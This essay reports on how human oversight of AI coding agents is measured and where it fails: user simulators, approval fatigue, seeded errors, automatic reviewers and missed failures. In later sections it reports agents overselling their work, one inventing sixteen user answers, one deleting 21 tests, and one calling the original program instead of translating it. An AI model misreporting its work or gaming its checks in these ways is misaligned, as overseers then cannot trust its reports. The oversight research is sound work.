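*SWE-INTERACT* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026) uses a simulated user modeled on the expert nitpickers in Baumann and colleagues' data, rather than on any individual user. The simulator starts with a vague request, inspects the agent's files and reveals one requirement at a time. The 75 tasks come from existing coding benchmarks, so the original tests can check the final code.

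The agents completed far fewer tasks when the simulator revealed the instructions gradually than when they had the full instructions at the start. Claude Opus 4.8 fell from 50.7% to 26.7%, and GPT 5.5 fell from 48.0% to 24.7%. In the failed runs, about a third of the problems identified were requirements that the agent had received earlier but never carried out. Another 12% were requirements that the simulator never revealed, which is a flaw in the simulator.

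Most messages in these sessions deliver new requirements, so the number of messages isn't a count of corrections. But the team ran the same tasks with different versions of the simulator, which shows how much the message count depends on the simulator. One version used a neutral user who gives the requirements more readily, and the others used the nitpicker, played by two different models.

| Agent | Neutral user | Nitpicker, played by Claude Opus 4.7 | Nitpicker, played by GPT 5.5 |
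|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.0 | 7.8 | 14.7 |
| GPT 5.5 | 3.7 | 7.0 | 12.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.6 | 6.9 | 11.8 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 3.3 | 6.5 | 9.9 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 2.4 | 3.0 | 3.7 |

The same agent on the same tasks can receive 4 messages or 15, depending on the user simulator. This is partly because GPT 5.5, when simulating the user, tends to reveal requirements one by one, while Claude Opus 4.7 sometimes groups them. In *Do Personalized Skills Help Coding Agents?* (2026), the simulator asks about only the most important unmet request each time, or ends the session. *SWE-Journey* (2026) uses four types of user. A figure such as "7 messages per task" is therefore hard to interpret without a description of the simulator.

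The order of the agents is the same in all three columns, which suggests that relative counts can be more reliable than absolute ones. But a reliable order can still be misleading. Kimi K2.6 received the fewest messages because it usually submitted its work after the first round of feedback, before the simulator could send more. With either nitpicker, it completed 14.7% of the tasks, which was the lowest success rate or tied for the lowest.

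Applying SWE-WhatIf's formula to these averages would put Kimi K2.6 first, so the earlier example of agent C is plausible. With Claude Opus 4.7 playing the user, dividing the success rate by one more than the number of messages gives 3.7 for Kimi K2.6 and 3.2 for GPT 5.5, which had the highest success rate. (The number of real messages would be the same for every agent, so it doesn't affect the order.) Kimi K2.6 also comes first with GPT 5.5 playing the user.

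Success rates also varied with the simulator. Claude Opus 4.8 beat GPT 5.5 by 30.7% to 24.0% when GPT 5.5 played the user, but lost by 22.7% to 25.3% when Claude Opus 4.7 did. This reversal may be noise, since each run had only 75 tasks, but testing with one simulator would have hidden it.

Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, found a similar effect in customer service. They kept the same agent, GPT-4o, and changed only the model playing the customer. The agent's success rate ranged from 67.0% to 75.9%.

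They also recruited real people for 18 of the tasks, which they had sorted by how often the agent succeeded with a simulated customer. On tasks with a 60% success rate in simulation, the agent succeeded with 39% of American participants. On tasks where it had always failed in simulation, it succeeded with 31%. Some of these differences would appear even with a perfect simulator, because they sorted the tasks using only five runs each, and the agent probably failed all five runs of some tasks by chance.

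The simulator also matched some people better than others. Across difficulty levels, the average gap between simulated and real success rates was about 12 percentage points for speakers of Standard American English and 20 points for speakers of African American Vernacular English. An agent that does well with simulated users may therefore do considerably worse with some real users.

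## How oversight fatigue lets errors through

Oversight fatigue is the decline in a person's scrutiny as requests for review and correction pile up. Someone who has just approved 39 harmless commands may barely glance at the fortieth, whereas a user simulator can check it as carefully as the first. Fatigue lowers the detection rate, so the person makes fewer corrections even though the agent makes just as many errors.

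Ordinary work with an agent encourages programmers to skim approval prompts, because skimming saves time immediately and rarely brings a penalty they could learn from. Suppose one prompt in 400 asks for something harmful. At agent A's rate of 40 prompts an hour, the programmer would see one such request every ten hours. Reading all 400 prompts for 15 seconds each would take 100 minutes, while skimming them for 3 seconds each would take 20 and lead to the same result in 399 cases. If the programmer approves the harmful request, the damage may not show until days later, and nobody may connect it with that approval.

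For *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues interviewed 12 regular users of AI tools about times they had accepted work without checking it. One checked the system's work at first but stopped once it seemed reliable. Some deliberately checked less when little was at stake, which is sensible. But several realized only after something had gone wrong that they had stopped checking.

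### Anthropic's experiment with a dangerous command

In August 2026, Anthropic announced that an automatic reviewer would replace most of Claude Code's approval prompts by default. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) supports the change with an experiment on how well people review those prompts. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behavior. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no harm.

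Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

With this many testers, the margin of error on the 13.6% is only about two percentage points. But the testers were in a test environment, with none of their own code or data at risk, and a programmer who could lose a week's work might read more carefully. On the other hand, the testers knew they were being evaluated and the command was obviously dangerous, so a subtler one might have got past even more people.

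The decline from 17% to 5% is harder to interpret. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two figures come from different people, and Anthropic doesn't state whether it randomized the position of that prompt. Hasty testers might refuse 5% of dangerous commands at any time and get through more prompts, while careful testers might refuse 20% and rarely reach their fiftieth prompt. The refusal rate would then fall as the number of prompts rose, even if nobody's attention had declined. Giving each tester several dangerous prompts at random positions would distinguish fatigue from differences between testers.

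Anthropic also had a product to justify. Its numbers may still be right, but the announcement omits useful details, such as how many testers had seen 50 prompts and how often testers refused harmless commands.

Even early in the session, about 83% of testers approved the dangerous command. Fatigue from earlier prompts can account for at most the increase in approvals after that, so most of the misses need another explanation.

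### Four causes of missed errors

Long before coding agents existed, psychologists and medical researchers documented several possible reasons why people miss errors. One is that vigilance declines over time. In 1943, Norman Mackworth began investigating why British radar operators missed German submarines. He had observers watch a pointer that moved around a blank clock face in regular steps and report the occasional double step. Accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half hour. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) describes a slower decline over the rest of the two-hour watch.

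Mackworth's test is more like watching an agent's commands scroll past than answering approval prompts, because a double step is gone in a moment, while a prompt stays on the screen until the person answers it. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* draws the same distinction between vigilance tasks and reading medical images.

People also miss errors because they rely too much on automation. In a 1993 experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, people steered a simulated aircraft and managed its fuel while an automatic system looked after the engines. When the system was consistently reliable or consistently unreliable, they noticed about a third of its failures. When its reliability kept changing, they noticed about four fifths. People who had only the engines to monitor caught nearly all the failures. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded in a 2010 review that experts are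 also prone to this complacency and that simple practice doesn't cure it. A programmer who answers email while a dependable agent works is in much the same position as the participants who had several tasks.

People also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. In an artificial baggage-screening task run by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), participants missed about 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, and about 30% when only 1% did. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* notes that trained radiologists and airport screeners show the effect too. One explanation is that people stop searching sooner when they expect to find nothing. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, attribute most misses in their study of 60 people to wandering attention. Rarity may explain part of the 83%, because dangerous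 commands are rare from the first prompt onward.

Habitual overriding is best known from hospitals, where prescribing software warns doctors about drug interactions and allergies. Van der Sijs and colleagues reviewed studies of these alerts in 2006 and found that clinicians overrode 49% to 96% of them. Many overrides are justified, for example when a patient has taken both drugs safely for years. In a 2017 primary care study, Ancker and colleagues found that clinicians were about 30% less likely to accept a reminder with each additional reminder in the same visit. Repeated alerts about the same patient also lowered acceptance. But clinicians didn't override a newly introduced alert more often as the months went by, so the number and repetition of alerts seem to matter more than how long clinicians have been receiving them.

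### Lost sensitivity or a higher threshold

When a person refuses fewer dangerous commands, they may have become worse at recognizing danger, or they may need stronger signs of danger before they refuse. *Beyond detection rate* points out that the detection rate alone can't distinguish these explanations. Signal detection theory distinguishes them by also using the false alarm rate, which here is the share of harmless commands the person refuses.

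The theory assumes that each command gives the reviewer some impression of danger. Dangerous commands give a stronger impression on average, but the two kinds overlap. The reviewer refuses any command whose impression exceeds a threshold. If the impressions of each kind follow bell curves of equal width, then

sensitivity (d′) = z(detection rate) − z(false alarm rate)

threshold = −z(false alarm rate)

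The function z converts a rate into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations. A rate of 50% gives 0 and a rate of 5% gives −1.64. Sensitivity is the distance between the middles of the two curves, and the threshold here is measured from the middle of the harmless curve.

The table applies this to Anthropic's 17% and 5%. The experiment's false alarm rate is unknown, so the early 3% is an assumption. Each later row shows what we would expect under a different explanation.

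| | Dangerous commands refused | Harmless commands refused | Sensitivity | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the session | 17% | 3% | 0.93 | 1.88 |
| Later, with a higher threshold | 5% | 0.5% | 0.93 | 2.57 |
| Later, with lower sensitivity | 5% | 3% | 0.24 | 1.88 |
| Later, reading only 3 prompts in 10 | 5% | 0.9% | 0.73 | 2.37 |

The three later rows have the same detection rate and differ only in how often the person refuses harmless commands. In the last row, the person judges the prompts they read as well as before but approves seven in ten without reading them. The formulas then wrongly indicate both lower sensitivity and a higher threshold.

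The right remedy depends on the cause. A clearer description of what a command does may help someone who can't tell dangerous commands from harmless ones, but it won't help someone who doesn't read the prompt.

Researchers have argued since the 1960s about why people miss more targets the longer they keep watch. Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, trace the dispute through 75 years of experiments. Reviews in the 1970s found that people mostly became more reluctant to report a target. A later meta-analysis of 138 experimental conditions found that sensitivity, the ability to tell targets from non-targets, usually fell as well. More recent critics reply that when false alarms are already close to zero, they can't fall much further, so a higher threshold for reporting can look like lost sensitivity. Klein and Feltmate accept that this happens but think it goes too far to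 reject sensitivity loss altogether.

Scarce false alarms are also a problem with approval prompts. In a session with 40 prompts, a false alarm rate of 3% produces about one mistaken refusal, and a rate of 0.5% usually produces none. Telling the explanations apart would therefore require records from many sessions.

### What a 97% acceptance rate can show

Anthropic also reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, and suggests that many are clicking by reflex. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an earlier article, put the figure at 93%. But an attentive person would also approve nearly everything if nearly everything were harmless. Suppose that 10 of every 1,000 requests are harmful, and compare two invented reviewers:

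| | Careful reviewer | Careless reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Harmless requests refused | 20 of 990 | 30 of 990 |
| Acceptance rate | 97% | 97% |
| Detection rate | 100% | 0% |

The careful reviewer's 20 other refusals might be commands that were safe but that the person preferred to do differently. In general,

acceptance rate = 1 − (harmful share × detection rate) − (harmless share × false alarm rate)

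If 1% of requests are harmful, catching all of them instead of none lowers the acceptance rate by only one percentage point. The acceptance rate is therefore almost useless for measuring how many harmful requests people catch. The rise from 93% to 97% is also ambiguous, since the agent may have started asking for fewer unwanted things.

Anthropic contrasts the 97% with plans, 39% of which users reject. This shows that the same group will readily refuse something, but not necessarily that they read plans more carefully. A plan contains many decisions, so it gives users more to disagree with, and some may reject one because they have changed their minds. An experimenter would have to put known faults into both plans and prompts to compare how carefully users read them.

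Users' settings are stronger evidence that people find the prompts tiresome. According to Anthropic, 62% of users had at some point switched off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and 25% of interactive sessions started with the checks off. No prompts appear in those sessions, so the 97% figure excludes the people who had stopped reviewing altogether.

A prompt can also give too little information for even a careful reader to judge the request. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and users' files, and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but the script could contain anything. The user would have to open the file to check, and few people will do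 that forty times an hour.

### Seeded errors

The reliable way to measure a reviewer's detection rate is to deliberately place known errors, called seeded errors, in the material they review. If the reviewer catches 12 of 20 seeded errors, their detection rate for errors of that kind is 60%.

Airports have used this method for years under the name threat image projection. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) explain in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* that the system inserts a false image of a gun or explosive into the X-ray of a real traveler's bag. A screener who spots it learns at once that it was a test. Screeners whose monthly results fall below a standard must take more training.

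Anthropic's dangerous command was a seeded error of this type. Changing only the text of a prompt is fairly safe. But most errors that people correct in agents' work aren't dangerous commands, and some are omissions that no approval prompt would show. To test whether a programmer notices skipped tests, an experimenter could have the agent skip them and report that it is done. Someone must then make sure the tests run before anyone uses the code.

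Seeding work with test items can change the behavior it measures. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues had 102 students search for a letter T among Ls, with a T in 10% of the images. Adding 50 test images, either scattered among the 250 real ones or in a single block, helped students find more of the real targets without noticeably more false alarms. Later experiments suggested that the benefit came from making targets seem more common, not from the feedback on the test images. If seeding makes people more alert, the measured detection rate will be higher than in ordinary work.

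When students searched for two letters, the planted images helped most with the letter that appeared in them more often. Similarly, a programmer who sees only planted deletion commands may get better at spotting deletions but still miss a subtle change to the interface file.

The method also takes time. At the students' ratio of one planted image to five real ones, agent A's 40 prompts would need 8 planted ones added. A lower rate is less of a burden, but measuring the detection rate then takes longer. Estimating it to within about ten percentage points takes roughly 100 seeded errors. At one per hour-long session, that means 100 sessions, so it makes sense to pool a team's results.

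Seeding errors is also a form of deception. People should agree beforehand to work that contains seeded errors, even if they don't know where they are. Afterwards the experimenter has to reveal and remove every one. The experimenter also needs to settle in advance whether managers will see individual scores, because people who fear for their jobs may hunt for the seeded errors and neglect their real work. If seeding is frequent, people might even start to dismiss a real danger as another test.

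### Studies of people reviewing agents' work

Dissanayake and colleagues had 36 people each do six short Python tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a planted defect that broke one of the written requirements but passed the automatic checks. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions.

Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. After 34 of the 43 misses, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5. When a defect made the checks fail, they readily identified the problem. Some who missed a silent defect had run only generic checks. Others produced no evidence of the defect or misinterpreted the evidence they saw. Passing tests can also give false reassurance in everyday work. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) found in interviews with 17 experienced developers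 that some treated test results as a guarantee of correct code.

Detection rose during the session, from 28% in the first three tasks to 51% in the last three, after participants had seen which of their earlier solutions were wrong. Practice may have helped too. People can miss most silent errors without being tired, so a low detection rate doesn't prove fatigue.

The effect of a visible failure was short-lived. Participants caught 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Those 11 tasks involved just six people, so the size of the difference is very uncertain.

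The study also shows that scrutiny is hard to measure from activity. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it, but they weren't typing for much of the extra time. Eye movements and heart rate didn't reliably distinguish the two kinds of task. Time on task may be a better sign of scrutiny than clicks or keystrokes, although participants spent some of that time fixing the defect.

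Field data covers longer periods but can't show which errors reviewers missed. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' code on the code-sharing site GitHub. Between the first and last tenth of their reviews, the approval rate rose from 28% to 42% and comments per review fell from 1.01 to 0.79. Approval of code written by people fell over roughly the same period in the same projects, so the reviewers weren't just becoming more lenient overall.

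This pattern fits oversight fatigue, but it also fits agents writing better code that needs fewer comments. The reviewers' experience predicted approval better than the calendar date did, which is some evidence against the agents simply having improved. But a team may also learn over time which tasks suit its agent. Yu, Jia and colleagues didn't measure code quality, so they can't tell whether more errors got through.

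*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 203 developers, 64% of whom said they often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% said this, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could easily be chance. Developers who review finished code carefully evidently don't always review approval prompts carefully. Those who knew of security incidents or bad practices involving agents were more likely to often approve actions without close review (70%) than those who didn't (43%). Reminding people of the risks may therefore do little. Mackworth similarly found that urging observers to pay attention had no effect.

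### What the remedies do to burden and misses

A remedy can reduce the burden of answering prompts, the number of harmful requests that get through, or both. It can also reduce one by increasing the other. Removing all prompts, for example, eliminates the burden but lets every harmful request through.

The best direct test gives little support for the idea that people read prompts more carefully when there are fewer of them. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant for one day of email, travel and shopping. The assistant attempted 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond its assigned task. One group reviewed every action. Another reviewed only the 10 that a model had flagged, including all 7 that overreached. A third first set rules to allow, ask about or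 forbid each of four kinds of action.

| | Approve every action | Model flags actions | User's own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Total time | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |
| Overreaching actions blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Prompts for overreaching actions approved | 40% | 46% | 67% |

Removing eight harmless prompts didn't make people refuse more of the overreaching actions. People who wrote their own rules did worst. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved most of what the assistant asked for. Setting the rules may have made them feel protected.

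The study took about 11 minutes per person, too short for much fatigue to develop, so fewer prompts could still help over a working day. Some approvals may not have been mistakes. Most people let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which they may have found useful. Yan also recruited some of the participants who had rules later than the rest, which weakens the comparison.

Automatic review takes the person out of most decisions. Claude Code's reviewer is a language model that sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations, which might bias it toward a bad decision. In Anthropic's tests, the reviewer wrongly blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 real actions, so it adds few interruptions, but it let through 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorized. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified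 the danger but treated something the user had said as permission.

With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could be between about 9% and 30%. The cases also came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later, so the sample excludes errors that nobody noticed. Anthropic acknowledges that automatic review could be a step backward for someone who checks every action carefully, but it is probably a large improvement for someone who approves most dangerous commands.

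*Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* (Gomes and McPeak) describes a similar reviewer in Cursor, which blocks about 4% of the actions it examines. The agent receives the reason for the block and can often find a safer way to continue without asking the person. This further reduces the person's burden, but they may never learn that the agent tried something unsafe.

Neither reviewer is designed to enforce ordinary instructions. Claude Code's version lets the agent edit files inside the project without review, so an unwanted change to agent A's interface file would pass. It also has nothing to block when the agent skips the tests. Automatic review can therefore remove all 40 of agent A's prompts and still leave the programmer with the same five corrections and the same missed error. A check that enforces the instruction to run the tests would address that error.

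Reviewing a plan instead of each step replaces many small decisions with one larger one, before the agent has wasted any work. But a sound plan can still lead to faulty work. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) found in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* that people who accepted a wrong answer often justified it by saying the agent's process looked reasonable. People found fewer errors with a flowchart of the process than with either of the other two experimental displays. Reviewing a plan is therefore best for catching misunderstandings of the goal, and someone or something still has to check the result.

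Better displays can have mixed effects too. The same team designed one that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. In a test with 12 people, it helped them find errors faster but not noticeably more accurately. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right.

Breaks are the remedy with the longest research record. Mackworth found that a half-hour rest, feedback on the observer's results, or even a telephone call could restore performance. Klein and Feltmate also describe an experiment in which a 30-second pause every five minutes, or 6 minutes an hour, greatly reduced the decline. Breaks should help when attention fades, but not when a prompt hides what a command does or when reviewers expect few errors. Slowing reviewers down is unlikely to be enough to counter that low expectation. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues found that forcing people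 to wait before answering didn't eliminate the extra misses that occur when targets are rare.

### Watching and interrupting instead

Many experienced users would argue that approving each step is the wrong way to supervise an agent. In the log data, they turn off prompts more often than less experienced users but also interrupt more. They can save their attention for when the agent seems to be going wrong. In the survey by Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 57% of developers said they watch the agent's output and step in when needed.

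Watching an agent and stepping in when needed seems suited to some errors. The developers' most common reasons for stepping in were that the agent had misunderstood the task (65%), chosen a poor approach (54%) or changed more than they had asked for (51%). A person can often see such problems develop over several minutes and stop them in time. Only 34% named a risky or destructive command, which may finish before anyone can react. Watching would therefore work best alongside automatic blocks on actions that can't be undone.

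Watching an agent for rare errors is close to Mackworth's clock test, and doing other work at the same time encourages over-reliance on the agent. One person Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed scrolled through YouTube while the agent worked. In the survey, developers who gave their agents more autonomy also tended to approve more actions without close review, so they didn't appear to compensate with closer checks elsewhere.

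Experienced users' higher interruption rate shows that they are paying some attention, but it doesn't show what share of the agent's errors they catch. Similarly, a 97% acceptance rate doesn't show what share of errors other users miss. Seeding the same errors into the work of people who watch the agent and people who approve each step, and recording their time, would show what share of the errors each group catches and how long each group spends supervising.

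## When a low correction count misleads

Suppose the programmer from agent A's session gives the same work to agent B (not the agent B in the earlier scoring example). The session again has 20 turns, 15 opportunities and 6 errors, but the programmer corrects only 2 of the errors.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Errors / opportunities | 6 / 15 | 6 / 15 |
| Corrections | 5 | 2 |
| Missed errors | 1 | 4 |
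| Corrections per turn | 25% | 10% |
| Detection rate | 0.83 | 0.33 |

Agent B broke its instructions as often as agent A, and its finished work contains four times as many errors, but it looks more than twice as good by corrections per turn.

A reader can't tell agent B from a better agent by looking only at a log of corrections. Agent B made 6 errors, and the programmer corrected the 2 they caught. The programmer would also make 2 corrections if an agent made only 2 errors and they caught both. In the earlier identity, 15 × 0.40 × 0.33 and 15 × 0.13 × 1.00 both come to about 2.

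Some measures count silence as approval. A Stanford web page presents the data of Baumann and colleagues as a test of agents, and it marks every answer as accepted unless the developer's next message pushes back. By that rule, the programmer accepted 75% of agent A's turns and 90% of agent B's.

### Estimating what the person missed

Rearranging the identity gives

errors = corrections / detection rate

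so a separate estimate of the detection rate solves the problem. Suppose that, over many similar sessions, the programmer catches 25 of 30 seeded errors with agent A and 10 of 30 with agent B. The estimates are then 5 / 0.83 = 6 errors for agent A and 2 / 0.33 = 6 for agent B, and agent B's advantage disappears.

The estimate is rough because, with 10 catches out of 30, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 17% to 53%. Agent B's 2 corrections could therefore mean anything from 4 to 12 errors. The estimate is also valid only if the seeded errors are about as hard to notice as the real ones.

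A second reviewer can provide an estimate without seeding. Suppose a colleague reads the record of agent B's session and finds 3 errors, of which the programmer had corrected 1. If the programmer caught a third of all the errors, as with the colleague's 3, then the programmer's 2 corrections again suggest 6 in total. Ecologists estimate fish populations in a similar way, by marking some fish and checking how many of a later catch have marks. The method assumes that the two people miss errors independently. If both overlook the same subtle errors, the estimate will be too low.

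### Failures without a complaint

*Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026) examined how often people let a failure pass without comment. A language model labelled 100,000 English conversations with ChatGPT from 2023 and 2024, and found failures in 63% of them. In 79% of the failed conversations, the user gave no overt sign that anything was wrong. The failures were visible in 12% and a mixture in 9%.

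The 79% can include errors that users noticed, because a user who sees a bad answer may just close the window. In 63% of all conversations, the user sent only one message and so never replied to the answer. In longer conversations, the invisible share fell to 50%.

The labels are also less certain than they look. Two models agreed well on them (kappa of 0.84) when both worked from the same summary of warning signs, but less well (0.62) when they read the conversations directly. Even when the models agree on a label, they may both be wrong.

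To see whether newer models have the same problem, Potts and Sudhof had four of them answer 2,000 of the single-message requests. The failure rate fell from 41.7% to under 10%, and the vast majority of the remaining failures were still invisible. But no user read the new answers, so nobody could have complained about them. These results are therefore very weak evidence about how often people object, though they are good evidence that newer models fail less.

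A low correction count may be less misleading for coding than for the average topic. Among the ten most common topics, software development was most strongly associated with visible failures, perhaps because code that doesn't run is hard to ignore.

### Harder tasks and more demanding users

*A paradox of AI fluency* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026) uses about 21,000 ChatGPT conversations to show how much a count of complaints can depend on the users and their tasks. A language model graded how skillfully each user worked with the AI. The last row below is the product of the two rows above it.

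| | Least fluent users | Most fluent users |
|---|---|---|
| Average task complexity, from 1 to 5 | 1.5 | 3.1 |
| Conversations with a failure | 24% | 64% |
| Share of those failures that were visible | 12% | 59% |
| Conversations with a visible failure | 3% | 38% |

The most fluent users had failures in 2.7 times as many conversations as the other group, but visible failures in about 13 times as many. If the two groups had used different products, counting complaints would have greatly exaggerated the difference in how often the products failed.

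More fluent users had both more success and more visible failures, after adjusting for task complexity, conversation length and topic. An expert may therefore get better work out of an agent while making its correction count look worse. The same may be true of experienced Claude Code users, who interrupt more often than new ones.

Harder tasks can raise or lower the correction count. In the same analysis, complex tasks failed more often, but their failures were less likely to be visible. An agent doing difficult work could therefore receive more corrections because it makes more errors, or fewer because people can't recognize them. One researcher describes the first possibility in Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*. The researcher often gives agents hard tasks that are difficult to check, and thinks this makes their misleading reports both more common and more visible.

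The fluency comparison is partly circular, because the model that graded users' fluency gave them credit for refining and questioning the AI's answers, which also makes failures more visible. The conversations also involved chatbots from 2023 to mid-2025, so the exact ratios may not apply to today's agents.

### Giving up, and finding errors later

The most common pattern in the failed conversations of the first Potts and Sudhof study was the "walkaway", in which the user leaves without reaching their goal and without complaining. Walkaways are hard to identify because a user who leaves may have been satisfied with a partial answer.

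When a person gives up on an agent, the correction count can fall while the person's work increases. Suppose agent A's programmer had lost patience after turn 5 and finished the job by hand. The session would have 3 corrections instead of 5, although the programmer would have done most of the work. The correction rate per turn would rise from 25% to 60% even though the count fell.

Other errors appear only when someone reviews or uses the work. In METR's *Research Update* (2025), early-2025 agents attempted 18 real tasks from two large software projects. They often wrote working code that nobody could easily use as it was, because of problems with test coverage, formatting or general quality. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) reports that project maintainers would have rejected many solutions that passed a well-known benchmark's automatic tests. METR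 cautions that the agents might have done better with human feedback, so these results show what problems can remain when nobody corrects an agent as it works.

Security flaws are especially easy to miss during a session, so a low correction count doesn't rule them out. Baumann and colleagues found that developers pushed back about equally often whether they or the agent wrote the committed code. But a scanning program flagged 0.47 new vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines when the agent had written nearly all the code, compared with 0.12 when people had written it all. The scanner can raise false alarms, and people may use agents for different kinds of code, so the agents may not account for the whole difference.

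Evaluators can count errors found after a session ends by tracing each later fix back to the session that introduced the error. The follow-up period needs to be the same for every agent, say 30 days, because older work has had more time for its faults to appear.

### When an agent oversells its work

A programmer has less reason to check the tests if the agent reports that they all passed. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (2026), from the research lab Transluce, examined how often agents make such claims without good reason. Transluce defines overselling as telling the user things that would make a reasonable person think the work is more complete or better checked than the record shows.

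A language model judged each session and called a case severe if the behavior was flagrant or had serious consequences, such as untested code going live. A second model then argued the agent's side in every severe case and decided whether the verdict should stand.

The judge found severe overselling in 1.8% of 4,788 sessions from Baumann and colleagues' collection and 0.1% of 3,627 sessions from Transluce's own data. The difference could come from the users, the tasks or the models. Transluce warns against using its data to compare models because people gave different models different work.

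In one severe case, the agent asked the user sixteen questions through a broken tool that returned empty replies. The agent invented all sixteen answers and saved them as the user's decisions. The user noticed and asked where the answers had come from. A user who trusted the agent's summary would not have corrected anything.

The 1.8% leaves out milder cases, and the team had trouble detecting what agents left unsaid. The judge also counted misleading claims that the agent later withdrew. The study didn't measure whether overselling led people to make fewer corrections, though it very likely did. If agent B had falsely reported that its tests passed, this could explain some of the missed errors even if the programmer was paying attention.

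### Work that moves elsewhere

Each of the following can also lower the correction count without saving anyone time, because people do the same work at another time or someone else does it.

Longer instructions can reduce corrections but take more time to write than they save. Suppose a programmer takes 20 minutes to write a specification that prevents three 2-minute corrections per session. The programmer is 14 minutes behind after the first session, and the specification saves time overall only from the fourth. Baumann and colleagues found that developers put more effort into prompting, relative to the amount of code committed, when the agent wrote nearly all of that code.

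If a clarifying question takes 30 seconds to answer and a correction takes 2 minutes, the agent's questions take more time than they save unless they prevent at least one correction for every four asked. If each question also interrupts the programmer's other work, the questions have to prevent more corrections than that.

**Later clean-up.** Agent B's programmer made 3 fewer corrections than agent A's and so saved 6 minutes, but left 3 more errors in the work. If each error takes 10 minutes to find and fix later, the programmer loses 24 minutes overall. Missing the errors would save time only if the later fixes averaged under 2 minutes each, as they might in a script that nobody uses again.

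*Mostly Automatic Translation of Language Interpreters from C to Safe Rust* (Wang, Paulsen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of agents that translated six programs into Rust, a programming language that prevents many memory errors. When the agents got stuck, they escalated the problem first to a delegate agent that answered on the user's behalf. The delegate resolved 96 of the 125 escalations, and the other 29 reached the user.

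Those 29 took about 5 minutes each, roughly two and a half hours in total, while the system ran for 291 hours. If the other 96 would have taken as long, the delegate saved about 8 hours. It probably saved less, because it mostly handled routine problems such as badly formatted output, temporary connection errors and limits on the number of attempts. These seem safe to hand over, since they don't depend on what the user wants.

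Some of the other 29 did need a person. In one, a checking agent had removed 21 tests it was supposed to update. A delegate that approved the removal would have lowered the number of interventions and made the result worse.

The finished translations passed all the tests the system had been given, but only 62% to 92% of the tests it had not been given. One of the researchers spent 10 to 20 hours per program preparing these additional tests, far longer than the user spent answering escalations. That work was for the study, but anyone who wanted to rely on the translations would need to do some similar checking and then fix the faults.

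The system's main aid was translating a stripped-down program first and then restoring its features in stages. The researchers also ran the system without this aid.

| Program | In stages: interventions | In stages: unseen tests passed | All at once: interventions | All at once: unseen tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| awk | 1 | 79% | 6 | 72% |
| wren | 8 | 92% | 13 | 86% |
| picoc | 4 | 70% | 2 | 49% |
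| pocketpy, first attempt | 11 | 62% | 0 | 15% |

Translating all at once gave worse results for all of these programs, but needed more interventions for two of them and fewer for the others. The run with no interventions had the worst result. Its translating agent had called the original program instead of translating it, and after the system caught this, the managing agent eventually gave up. Each row compares single runs, so the exact differences are uncertain.

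Moving work out of the session is a real saving if total human time falls and the result is at least as good. The total has to include time the user and other people spend before, during and after the session. For a delegate agent, it also makes sense to check a sample of its answers against what the user would have decided.

### California's disengagement reports

Self-driving cars show what can go wrong when outsiders judge companies by a count of human takeovers. California used to require companies testing these cars to report disengagements every year. *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode*, in the California Code of Regulations, defined these as times when the technology failed or when safe operation required the test driver to take control immediately.

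Whether safety "requires" a takeover is a judgement. A cautious driver may take over at the first sign of doubt, and the company then has to decide whether that counts. Even California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) later described the old rule more broadly than its text, writing in its *Final Statement of Reasons* that companies had to report any deactivation, including routine and precautionary ones. Two companies could therefore reasonably have counted different things.

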